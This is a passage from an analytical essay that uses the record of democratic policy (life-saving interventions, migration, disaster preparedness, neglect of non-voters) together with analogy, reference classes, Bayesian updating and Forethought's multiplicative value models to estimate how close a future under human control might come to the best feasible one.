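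Quoted alone, the 15-to-1 return on preparedness spending makes the whole policy look much worse than it is, because the ratio doesn't measure what share of the available benefit the government was missing. If the government had doubled its preparedness budget, and each additional dollar had prevented $5 of damage over its lifetime, the net gain would have been about $780 million for each year of extra spending. That is less than 5% of the $16.5 billion of damage that disasters did in an average year.

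The explanation for the neglect may also be partly wrong. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators typically assume. If so, politicians could win votes by spending more on it. That is also a problem for Wittman, because in a well-functioning political market politicians should already have noticed this opportunity.

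Tammy Tengs, John Graham and their colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis tried to measure the gap for policies that save lives. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) found that the median medical intervention cost $19,000 per year of life saved, while the median control on toxic substances cost $2.8 million. Tengs gave some extreme examples in a 1997 report for the NCPA, an American think tank. Screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but 20% of these babies went unscreened. Controlling radioactive emissions at certain phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, and the controls were fully in place.

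Tengs and Graham could also estimate national costs and benefits for 185 interventions. The interventions cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective interventions would have saved 1.23 million years of life, so American society saved 48% of what it could have. For the 139 proposed government regulations in the data, the figure was 45%.

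These are some of the few estimates of the fraction of the best that existing policy achieves, and they are close to half. They are not very reliable. The 185 interventions include private medical care as well as government policy, and the only benefit counted is extra years of life. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found a more basic problem. The Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. But Tengs had said that the calculation treated only 20 of the 185 as not implemented at all, so it must have counted at least 59 environmental measures as in use when no agency had required them.

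Tengs replied that, according to the experts the team consulted, companies might have adopted some of these measures without any regulation. Heinzerling thought it very unlikely that companies would voluntarily spend so much for so little. If they didn't adopt them, part of the money in the calculation was never spent, and nobody could have moved it to better uses. So 48% is probably too low, at least for years of life. Heinzerling asked for the data on which measures counted as implemented but got no answer, so the size of the error is unknown.

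Migration may be where governments leave the most value unused. Clemens (2011), in *Economics and Emigration*, reviewed models of removing all legal barriers to it, which often estimated gains of 50–150% of world GDP. Gains this large require at least half the population of poor countries to leave. Clemens checked the estimates with a simple calculation. Suppose a billion people live in a rich region and earn $30,000 a year, and six billion live in a poor region and earn $5,000. If half of the poor region moves and each migrant gains an average of $7,500, the total gain is about $23 trillion, or 38% of world GDP. Allowing for effects on everyone else, he thought 20–60% plausible.

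Later estimates are often much lower, because most people don't want to move. *Efficiency Gains from Liberalizing Labor Mobility* (Docquier and colleagues, 2015) used survey data in which about 400 million people said they wished to migrate, and estimated a gain of around 12% of world GDP, with a range of 7% to 17.9%. But the gain may grow over time. *Globalizing labor and the world economy* (Delogu, Docquier and Machado, 2018) included effects on education, and found that income per worker would rise by 12% in the short term and by about 52% after a century.

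The economist George Borjas doubts the large estimates for another reason, which Dustmann and Preston (2019) discuss in their review of this research. The models assume that billions of people could move to rich countries without bringing the institutions and habits that kept their own countries poor. If productivity depends on those institutions and habits, migration on that scale could make rich countries less productive and so shrink the gains. Nobody has observed migration that large, so the worry is hard to test.

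Another objection is that emigration harms the people left behind, especially when doctors and engineers leave. *From Root Causes to Shared Gains* (Clemens, 2025) reviews recent evidence against this. The prospect of working abroad encourages more people to train, as happened among Filipino nurses when the United States expanded their visas, and migrants help spread technology and trade. According to the best study Clemens found, emigration has raised real income per person in low-income countries by 6.7%.

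We can turn these estimates into a grade by dividing actual world income by what it would be without the barriers. A gain of 12% means the world now gets 89% of the attainable income, and a gain of 150% means it gets 40%. So the same policy could be quite good or very poor, depending on which model is right. The loss of welfare could also be larger than the loss of income, because most of the gain would go to poor people, for whom an extra dollar usually does more good.

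### Who is left out of the count

Citizens who vote for migration barriers may not see them as a failure. Suppose a country of 100 citizens could admit 10 foreigners, and that each foreigner would gain $15,000 a year while each citizen would lose $100. If only citizens count, admitting the foreigners would lose $10,000 a year, so keeping them out is the best available policy and scores 100%. If everyone counts equally, admitting them would bring a net gain of $140,000 a year, and keeping them out scores 0% because it achieves none of that gain.

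John Kennan, writing for IZA World of Labor, thinks a global referendum on free movement might pass with a large majority, but people who want to immigrate have no vote in the countries they want to enter. By his estimate, open borders would bring a net gain equal to about 112% of average income per worker in less developed countries. The estimate allows for the cost of living away from home and for the many people who would stay. Kennan also expects no lasting effect on wages in rich countries, because investment would catch up with the larger workforce. If he's right, voters there are blocking a very large benefit to others to avoid a small or temporary cost, or to protect things the model doesn't measure, such as national identity.

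Wittman can accept all this. In the example with 100 citizens, a candidate who offered to open the border would lose, so voters would get what they want. Disaster preparedness is a better test of his theory, because the voters who neglect it are among those it would benefit. A democracy that served its voters well could still fail other people affected by its policies.

Future people can't vote either. About half of the $15 return on preparedness arrives after the next election cycle, and some of it goes to people who are now too young to vote or not yet born. Governments often discount distant benefits heavily. American agencies long used annual discount rates of 3% and 7% to evaluate regulations. At 3%, preventing $1 million of harm a century from now is worth about $52,000 today, and at 7% it is worth about $1,150. There are good reasons to discount money, since we could invest it and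 future people may be richer. But a policy can pass a cost-benefit test at 7% and still fail when judged by everyone's welfare, because it does far more harm to later generations than it does good now. Almost none of the people affected by a decision about the long-term future are alive to vote on it.

Farm animals can't vote, and there are so many of them that giving their interests even a small weight matters. About 25 billion chickens are alive at any one time, most of them in crowded industrial farms. If one chicken's welfare counts for a hundredth of a person's, together they matter as much as 250 million people. Cheap meat looks like a success if chickens get no weight, but if each gets a tenth of a person's weight, current food policy may do more harm than good, which would put its grade below zero. We don't know the right weight, and the grade depends heavily on it.

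Including these groups has much less effect on the comparison between regimes, because autocrats have mostly neglected them too. Migration is one exception. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, have let in far more migrants relative to their size than any large democracy, and foreigners are a majority of their residents. Both countries have given those migrants few rights, but they show that a government that doesn't answer to voters can do more for foreigners' incomes than a democracy does.

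Premise 1 is therefore well supported if it means that democracies have fewer disasters than the alternatives but still miss large gains. The evidence that they achieve any particular fraction of what the best policy would is much weaker. The 48% figure for saving lives is the closest to a direct measurement, but it covers one area of policy in one country and includes money that may never have been spent. No comparable figure exists for government as a whole. Democratic policy could achieve well over half of what the best policy would for the citizens who choose it, yet have almost no net benefit, or even do net harm, when everyone it affects is counted.

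## What the democratic record can show about the long-term future

We can draw conclusions about the long-term future from the policies of elected governments only by analogy. In both cases, people with conflicting aims make decisions together without knowing enough. This similarity is relevant only if it helps to explain why policies turn out as they do, and if nothing about the long-term future would prevent it from having the same effect there.

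### When an analogy carries weight

Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they also share any other property one of them has. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains, there is no settled way to count properties, and whoever makes the argument chooses which ones to list. A supporter of the argument from democratic policy can list similarities such as bargaining, limited knowledge and human nature, while a critic can list differences such as vast wealth, AI advisers and a horizon of millions of years.

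Some similarities also make an analogy's conclusion less likely. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms live on Mars, which is also cold. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica than it is today but more likely to have life, because cold makes life harder. Similarly, if ignorance makes policy worse, a future in which voters know more is less like the present but gives us more reason to expect good policy.

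The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter tests in 1966. Her two main conditions are that the known similarities must be causally linked to the feature we want to infer, and that the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that link. For example, physicists once understood heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. The analogy failed by Hesse's standard when they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved as it flows.

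Paul Bartha thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Bartha's own version requires a clear connection of some kind between the known similarities and the inferred feature, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. We have to state the connection first, because it determines which differences are critical.

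Democratic policy falls short for several reasons, and each depends on different conditions:

| Why policy falls short | What this depends on | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Voters don't study policy | Good information takes effort to find | Perhaps not, if reliable advice is almost free |
| Small groups lobby for favours | A few people gain a lot and many lose a little | Probably, wherever someone can profit from a decision |
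| Vetoes protect existing policy | Many people or bodies must agree to a change | Only if people still share power |
| Governments neglect outsiders | Outsiders have no vote | Almost certainly, because most of those affected don't exist yet |

So the analogy is several analogies, some stronger than others. The one about vetoes might even suggest a new point. Nobody uses the resources of other star systems today, so a veto that protects the status quo would leave them unused. How great a loss that would be depends on how much good people could do with them.

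An analogy can also make a conclusion worth investigating without making it probable. Thomas Reid noted in 1785 that other planets orbit the Sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and he thought it "not unreasonable" that they might have inhabitants. A few similarities were enough to support such a modest claim, but Mill still gave the argument little weight because people knew so little about the other planets. Similarly, the argument from democratic policy gives us good reason to take an ordinary future seriously, but we need more support to assign it a probability, and more still for an estimate such as "about half of the best".

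### One case in many classes

Another approach is to treat the long-term future as a member of some class of events and ask how such events usually go. But every event belongs to many classes, and the estimate can depend on which one we use. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle about a rodeo that some people sneaked into without paying. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 10% if we class him with the Scouts and 33% if we class him with the Canadians, and there is no data on other Canadian Scouts to settle it.

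In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hajek argues that part of the problem disappears if we accept that all probabilities are conditional. The probability given that Alfred is a Scout can then differ from the probability given that he is Canadian without the two conflicting. But Hajek concedes that we still have to decide which probability should guide our beliefs.

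Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. If two models give different predictions for a large group of hospital patients, researchers can wait to see what happens to the patients and correct the model that was wrong. Humanity has only one long-term future, so nobody can use this method to choose between forecasts of it.

What we should expect depends heavily on the reference class we choose. We should expect a middling long-term future if we judge by the decisions of elected governments, and probably a worse one if we judge by those of everyone who has ever ruled a state. We could also compare the long-term future with difficult things that people have deliberately set out to achieve. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are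 common because engineers aimed at flight. The record of governments would be a poor guide if people pursued the best future that single-mindedly, but it is a better guide if they keep pursuing many other goals at once, as governments do.

### Richer, better advised and less able to undo mistakes

Great wealth and good advice should improve decisions, partly because a richer society could more easily compensate the people who lose from a good reform. But wealth and technology also raise the value of the best feasible future, so life can improve enormously while society achieves a smaller fraction of that value. Wealth raises the fraction only if people's choices improve enough to outpace the growth in what is possible. For example, a society might now achieve 40 units of value out of a possible 100. If its descendants achieve 4,000 out of a possible million, they are a hundred times better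 off, but the fraction has fallen from 40% to 0.4%.

Most of the policies in the democratic record were reversible, and democracies seem to be best at correcting mistakes. For example, a government might choose the better of two policies 60% of the time and have an even chance of correcting any remaining mistake at each of the next five elections. It would then end up with the better policy almost 99% of the time, compared with 60% if the original choice were permanent. Some choices about the long-term future may be permanent, such as giving an AI system a fixed set of goals and no way to change them. Performance on policies that governments could repeal would overstate how well people make such choices, so we lower our estimate. We soften this conclusion because people may take more care over a permanent choice, and a later government can't undo a good one.

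Permanence also makes a middling outcome less likely. A government that makes a hundred independent decisions, each equally likely to be perfect or worthless, will get about half of the available value, with a standard deviation of only five percentage points. If a single permanent decision determines all of the value, the expected value is still half, but the outcome is either perfect or worthless. Policy may look middling partly because we are averaging over thousands of decisions. If the long-term future depends on only a few decisions, it could be much better or much worse than anything in the record.

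### Those who cannot vote

The estimate falls when we count people who have no vote, because they will make up a much larger share of those affected. Suppose a government secures 60% of the possible benefit for voters but only 5% for everyone else. If voters account for 80% of the possible benefit, the government achieves 49% of the total. If they account for 1%, it achieves less than 6%, even though it serves voters just as well. Governments whose record looks middling when we count mainly voters could therefore produce a very poor long-term future.

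Groups that can't vote, such as children, can still be treated well. Governments spend heavily on children's schools and health because adults care about children. The 5% in this example would rise if people came to care more about future generations or other kinds of minds, even with no change in who votes. The outcome depends on how much the people in charge would give up for beings who can't reward or punish them.

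### Whether control would be democratic

Premise 2 is that people will settle the big questions by something like democratic compromise. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until roughly two centuries ago nearly all of them were dictatorships. One forum essayist saw this as a reason to expect democracy to decline. Trends that last a couple of centuries often reverse. For example, some small Greek states came close to full democracy for about two hundred years and then lost it. Witch-hunting spread rapidly in Europe from the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

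The essay's other main argument, about automation, draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites are more willing to accept democracy when they have less to fear from voters and more to fear from revolt. Industrialisation reduced the first fear and increased the second. A car factory is harder to divide up than a landed estate, and factory owners benefit when taxes pay for schools. Crowded cities and mass armies made ordinary people more dangerous to ignore. If machines could do all the work and suppress any protest, elites would have little reason to share power. They might also have more to lose from sharing it, because people living on welfare payments could vote for radical redistribution.

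The author estimated an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now than today, assuming that at least a million people exist then and still largely govern themselves. The author later decided that this was too high and lowered it to 65%, calling the figure mostly made up.

One reader pointed out that some trends have lasted much longer than two centuries, and that nobody has counted how many have. The spread of Christianity and of Islam, for instance, has not reversed. Another reader argued that dictatorship is the exception if we include the long period before states, when many anthropologists think people lived in bands that made decisions together. But some researchers now think many of those societies were larger and more unequal.

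*What plausible outside views are there?*, a reply to the same essay, starts from the premise that societies compete, so those with better systems grow stronger and the others copy them or disappear. Democracy may have spread because it handles information well in a large, complex society, in which case its rarity in the distant past matters less. According to the reply, this doesn't prove democracy will last, because a system that succeeded under past conditions may fail under new ones.

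In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on why democracy arose and survived. On this account, elites shared power largely because they needed soldiers, taxes and educated workers, and because economic growth made redistribution less threatening. Democracies then tended to grow faster, win more wars and make better use of information. AI could weaken nearly all of these advantages by replacing workers and soldiers and by helping autocrats process information. Von Knebel thinks the biggest threats are the automation of labour and the inequality that might follow.

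If people make the decisive choices in the next few decades, the present balance of power matters more than a forecast for the next thousand years. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. By the institute's estimates, as reported by Democracy Without Borders, 26% of people live in democracies, and only 7% live in liberal democracies, which also protect rights and limit the government's power. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that fall.

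How alarming these figures look depends on how we count. *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, a comment on a 2023 article by Little and Meng, makes this point about earlier data. It accepts weighting countries by population to describe the average person's situation, but recommends counting them equally to study trends among countries. In *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, Levitsky and Way criticize research on democratisation for swinging from extreme optimism in the 1990s to extreme pessimism today.

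One country with the most advanced technology might have more influence on the long-term future than a hundred others, so what happens in the United States or China could matter more than any worldwide average. The V-Dem Institute no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for over fifty years.

Undemocratic control would probably make the expected future worse, because rulers who need nobody's support have less reason to consider anyone else's interests. It would also make the future harder to predict, because so much would depend on the rulers' values.

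### The sample and the judges

The 87 democracies are not independent cases. They copy one another's constitutions, tax systems and regulations, and many inherited their institutions from the same few countries. If every pair has the same correlation *r*, then *n* democracies provide as much information about the average as *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent ones. With *r* at 0.1, 87 democracies are equivalent to about nine independent cases, and with *r* at 0.5, about two. We should therefore be less sure that middling policy is a general feature of shared decision-making rather than of one family of institutions, though this doesn't move the estimate up or down.

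Copying could still be a hopeful sign if countries mostly copy what works. But a policy can spread because it makes a country richer or stronger, or helps politicians win elections, without being good for everyone it affects.

Most of the economists and political scientists who evaluate democratic policy have lived and trained in democracies and share many of their fellow citizens' assumptions, so their judgments are not fully independent of the system they are evaluating. Even measuring how democratic a country is takes a lot of judgment. The V-Dem ratings draw on about 4,200 scholars and other experts, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026).

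A British writer in 1750 could have praised Parliament's handling of taxes and trade without counting the slave trade against it. If people who assess democracies today overlook something equally serious, their ratings are much too high. They may also be too harsh on some points, because a free press reports failures that a dictatorship would hide. But journalists are unlikely to expose a moral mistake that almost nobody recognises as one, so on balance these two errors are a reason to lower the estimate.

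### From a rank to a value

If a future ranks near the middle, we can work out its value only if we also know how value is distributed across futures. We can then compare it with the best feasible future, which Forethought puts at the 99.99th percentile. If value is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the median future is worth 0.5 and the best feasible future is worth 0.9999, so the median is worth about 50% of the best.

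The result is very different if value has a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Such a distribution can arise when many independent factors multiply together, and it has a long tail of very high values. The 99.99th percentile of a bell curve is 3.72 standard deviations above the median. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the median future is therefore worth *e*^(−3.72σ) of the best feasible one. If σ is 1, that is about 2.4%.

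| Rank of the future | Value spread evenly | Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | Lognormal, σ = 1 | Lognormal, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 50% | 16% | 2.4% | 0.06% |
| 90th percentile | 90% | 30% | 8.7% | 0.8% |
| 99th percentile | 99% | 50% | 25% | 6% |

With σ at 1, a future at the 99th percentile is worth only a quarter as much as the best. The chance of a mostly-great future is about one in 800, and the average future is worth 4% of the best. A lognormal distribution has no values below zero, so it leaves out futures worse than extinction. Including them would lower the average further.

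These columns are all equally consistent with a government that avoids the worst policies and misses the best. To choose between them, we need to know how much more value people could create with more resources or better aims, which depends mostly on moral philosophy and on what technology will make possible.

### How far the record should move a forecast

We can use Bayes' theorem to put rough numbers on this. Consider three invented hypotheses, in which the expected quality of the future under human control is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.01. Suppose we think each is equally likely before looking at how democracies have performed. These starting probabilities, called priors, give an average expected quality of 0.47.

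Next, we need the likelihood of middling policy on each hypothesis, which is how probable such policy would be if that hypothesis were true. If humanity were heading for a near-best future, we might expect somewhat better government by now. But today's institutions could still improve, so middling policy wouldn't be very surprising. Say its likelihood is 0.5 on that hypothesis and 0.8 on each of the others. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and scaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the updated probabilities:

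| Expected quality | Prior | Likelihood of middling policy | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.38 |

The average falls from 0.47 to 0.41, which is evidence against a near-best future, but not strong evidence. The hypotheses of 0.5 and 0.01 remain equally likely because middling policy is equally probable under both. They differ in how much of the possible value people would miss, and a government can do moderately well by everyday standards while missing either half of that value or 99% of it.

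Someone who thinks the record is stronger evidence could use a lower likelihood for the first hypothesis. At 0.1, the average falls to 0.29. But that likelihood implies that civilisations heading for a near-best future hardly ever have governments like ours at this stage, and it's hard to see how anyone could know that. It would also be a mistake to update once for each of the 87 democracies, because they share the same causes of middling policy and so aren't independent tests. Doing so would put the odds against the first hypothesis, compared with either of the others, at about 6 × 10¹⁷ to one, which is unreasonably confident.

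The update should be smaller if control might not be democratic. Suppose there is only a 35% chance that people will make the decisive choices by something like democratic compromise, and that the democratic record provides no evidence about the alternatives. If those alternatives have an expected quality of 0.47, the overall expected quality falls only to about 0.45.

Forecasters may also count the same evidence twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that analogies fit awkwardly into Bayesian reasoning, because people usually already know the facts behind them. Almost everyone who forecasts the long-term future has some idea of how governments behave, so the priors in this example have to be what a person would believe without that knowledge. Someone who already considered how governments behave when arriving at 0.47 shouldn't reduce that estimate to 0.41.

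### What would be better evidence

Better evidence would come from cases more like the choices ahead, such as the division of resources that nobody yet owns. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gave coastal countries rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, so a country's share depends largely on its coastline and not on how much good it could do with them. If people divide up space in a similar way, those who receive the most may not be those who would use it best. But there have been few settlements like this, and their terms depended on who had power at the time.

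How democracies treat those who can't vote in them may be more informative, especially how that treatment changes as societies grow richer. If people neglect future generations, foreigners or animals mainly because helping them costs too much, wealth should reduce the neglect. If the main reason is that people don't care about them, wealth may make little difference or even increase the harm. The evidence so far is mixed. The European Union has banned the barren battery cages in which most of its laying hens used to live, but people tend to eat more meat as their incomes rise.

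To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to measure what people give up as well as whether treatment improves. A ban on cages is weak evidence about people's values if eggs from uncaged hens cost the same, and stronger evidence if people accept a much higher price. A useful study might follow many countries over several generations to see whether people sacrifice a larger share of their income for voiceless groups as they get richer. It would also have to allow for countries copying each other's laws.

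With invented likelihoods again, the probability that such a study finds no rise might be 0.1 if expected quality is 0.9, 0.3 if it is 0.5, and 0.6 if it is 0.01. Starting from the updated probabilities in the table, finding no rise would lower the average from 0.41 to 0.22 and increase the probability of the 0.01 hypothesis from 38% to 62%. Finding a rise would increase the average to 0.52. On the likelihoods used here, more evidence of middling policy could never raise the probability of the 0.01 hypothesis above 50%.

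## Why a pleasant future might be a small fraction of the best one

A future that people enjoy living in might be worth half as much as the best feasible one, or a hundredth as much, and the record of democracies doesn't show which. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the fraction is probably small. They think hardly any of the futures that people might drift into would be even mostly great, so people would have to work out what is best and aim for it. Whether people would do that is a separate question.

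### Mistakes that contented people might not notice

Many past societies had terrible flaws that weren't obvious to the people in them. Slavery and the subjugation of women came from prevailing moral beliefs, not from a shortage of resources, and even the victims did not always see them as wrong. Common-sense utopia, the imagined society of a hundred billion free and happy people, has no obvious flaw, but a rich future society like it could make an equally serious mistake while everyone in it was content.

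A pleasant future might have the wrong number of people. Suppose its resources could support either 1 billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each, or 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the small population is worth 100 billion and the large one 1,000 billion, so choosing the small one loses 90% of the value. Critical-level views count only wellbeing above some positive level, and subtract any shortfall below it. If that level is 20, the small population is worth 80 billion and the large one is worth minus 1,000 billion, which is worse than having nobody at all. People in either population might be glad to be alive, so a wrong choice could go unnoticed.

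Digital minds may far outnumber biological ones. If people own them as they own software today, the minds might suffer, or they might have decent lives that are much worse than they could have been. Owning a being that matters morally might be wrong even if it enjoys its work, and switching it off might count as a death. If digital minds instead had full rights, including the vote, they could multiply quickly, become the majority and end up running everything, which would be a disaster if human values are what make a future worthwhile. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, Moorhouse described a similar disagreement between people who think a great future must be recognisably human and people who think it must be radically different from humanity. One group could score a world run by digital successors close to 1, and the other could score it close to 0.

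Philosophers also disagree about what wellbeing is. Hedonists think that only good and bad experiences matter. Others think that wellbeing is getting what you want, or that it includes things like knowledge and friendship whether or not they make you happy. This disagreement usually makes little difference to how to help people today, because health, money and education tend to improve people's lives according to all of these theories. It might matter much more in a society that could design new kinds of mind. Such a society could fill the world with beings that feel constant bliss but have no friends, knowledge or freedom. That future might be close to ideal if only experience matters, and nearly worthless if the other goods matter too.

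The first people to settle space might claim almost everything that anyone will ever be able to reach. If the rule is first come, first served, a few people who moved quickly could end up with most of it. Dividing it equally among everyone alive at the time would give galaxies to people who have no use for them or who would use them to do harm. Some environmentalists would rather leave it all as a nature reserve, but on many other views, leaving galaxies empty would waste them.

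Impatience could lose just as much value. Suppose that in 2100 people can start a project that adds one unit of value the next year but removes a quarter of a unit every year from 2250 onwards, for a million years. If they discount future value by 2% a year, the losses add up to only about 0.65 units, so the project looks worthwhile. Without discounting, the losses total about 250,000 units. A society might also ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or copy one excellent life trillions of times when variety was part of what mattered.

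Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how likely any of these mistakes is, and better advice could prevent some of them. Their main evidence that serious mistakes are common is that the present world looks like a moral catastrophe from many points of view. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases each year, opponents of abortion to the more than 70 million abortions each year, socialists to extreme inequality, and many religious people to widespread unbelief. These groups can't all be right, but if any of them is, the world is missing much of the value it could have. The list probably overstates how often a moral view implies this, because people tend to form moral movements around things they think are going badly, so a view on which society is doing fine is less likely to get a name.

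### Adding or multiplying

One mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent future if the things that matter multiply instead of adding up. Under total utilitarianism, for example, the value of a population is its size times its average wellbeing, so a population of any size has no value if its members can't feel anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that happiness, freedom and diversity might combine in a similar way, so that a world of happy, free clones would fall far short of the ideal.

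In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, so with five factors the average future is worth (1/2)⁵, or 0.031. The 75th percentile is barely higher, at 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future in this example, but their definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64. Relative to 0.64, the average future is worth about 5% of the best, and the median future about 1.5%.

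The number of factors makes a large difference:

| Number of factors | Average value | Best feasible value | Average as a share of the best | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 14% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% | 0.08% |

With five factors, a society that scores 0.8 on each only just has a mostly-great future. A society that scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth averages 0.77, but its future is worth only 6% of the best one.

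These results come almost entirely from the decision to multiply the five factors. If value were the average of the factors instead, the average future would be worth 0.5 and the best feasible one 0.92. The average future would be worth about 55% of the best, and most futures would be mostly great.

To support multiplying the factors, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. This person's wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to that of the luckiest people alive. The example is a good reason to think that the parts of a good life interact, but it doesn't show that one bad part can reduce the value of the whole to almost nothing, since few people would call that life worthless. If the worst possible mistake on any factor only halved the value, so that each factor ranged from 0.5 to 1, the average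 future would be worth about 29% of the best instead of 5%.

The factors may not be independent, either. A society wise enough to get population ethics right would probably also do better than average on digital minds. In the extreme case, all five factors have the same value, *u*, which still averages one half, and the future is worth *u*⁵, which averages 1/6. The best feasible future is then worth almost exactly 1, so the average future is worth 17% of the best. The chance of a mostly-great future rises from 0.6% to 13%. Real factors are probably correlated to some extent, so the model with independent factors is too pessimistic on this point, but even perfect correlation leaves the average future far below the best.

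Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse. If the value of the future depends on getting many factors right, people who fix one will still get most of the others wrong. With ten independent factors, perfecting one doubles the average value, but only from 0.001 to 0.002. Shulman thought there was much more to gain in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining lead people to get things right systematically, and where the main danger is a disruption such as a permanent dictatorship.

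MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. He accepted the objection for a hundred factors, but not necessarily for five. He suggested that work on the future might do the most good if value is the product of only a few factors. People could also concentrate on cases where society has got every factor right but one, or try to improve all the factors together. Moorhouse added that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future, even if no single factor improves on average. Preventing the kind of disruption that worried Shulman could be one way to do this.

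### If value keeps growing with resources

The toy model doesn't specify which moral views multiply or how severely. A more systematic approach is to ask how the value people could create depends on their resources. On a linear view, value grows in proportion to resources. If adding one solar system full of flourishing people is good, adding ten is ten times as good, no matter how many already exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that people could affect 20 billion galaxies, containing about 10²² stars. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Common-sense utopia, confined to a single solar system, would achieve about one part in 10²² even if it used that system perfectly.

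People have to use resources well, not just use all of them. If they use 80% of the available resources, and each unit does 60% as much good as it would in its best use, they achieve 48% of the possible value, just short of a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect typical uses to do far worse than 60%. On a linear view, each parcel of resources adds to the total independently of the others. Some arrangement of matter must then produce the most value per unit, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement could be as large as a planet with a long history, or as small as a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief experience of bliss. People would be very unlikely to choose it unless they were looking for it.

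How much they would lose depends on how much better the best arrangement is than the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, as a few cities are vastly larger than most. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he meant it literally. In a 2023 survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about how much better the best uses of resources are, because it relies on people's ratings of their own memories and measures intensity rather than how much value a given amount of energy can produce.

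Someone who is unsure whether the best use of resources is far better than an ordinary one should still take the possibility seriously. If there is a 10% chance that it is a million times better, its expected value is at least 100,000 times that of an ordinary use.

The tiny fractions also depend on there being at least a one in ten thousand chance that people will fill billions of galaxies and use them well, since otherwise the best feasible future would be much smaller. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people could settle other star systems, and probably would if humanity survived. But even if humanity could never leave the Milky Way, a society in one solar system would score close to zero on a linear view.

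In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether someone with a linear view might face diminishing returns after all. A utilitarian might use resources to try to create infinite value, or to make deals with distant civilisations that control far more than we do. The utilitarian would try the most promising approaches first, so later resources would add less. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that such a future would still have to be optimised for something very specific and unusual.

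### The gamble that seems absurd

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. If common-sense utopia is worth one part in 10²² of a near-best future, the gamble has about 10¹⁷ times the expected value. Many people would consider this consequence a refutation of the linear view.

Even a much less extreme gamble seems wrong to most people. MacAskill and finm compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a truly best future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. They admit their own intuitions strongly favour the guarantee. In this version, extinction comes centuries later and nobody alive today has to die early, so the wrongness of killing people can't fully explain the intuition.

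Part of the discomfort may be about choosing the gamble, which could be wrong even if it has more expected value. Someone with a linear view of value can still think it wrong to take fanatical gambles, which stake almost everything on a tiny chance of an enormous gain. But MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that even valuing the gamble so highly seems wrong.

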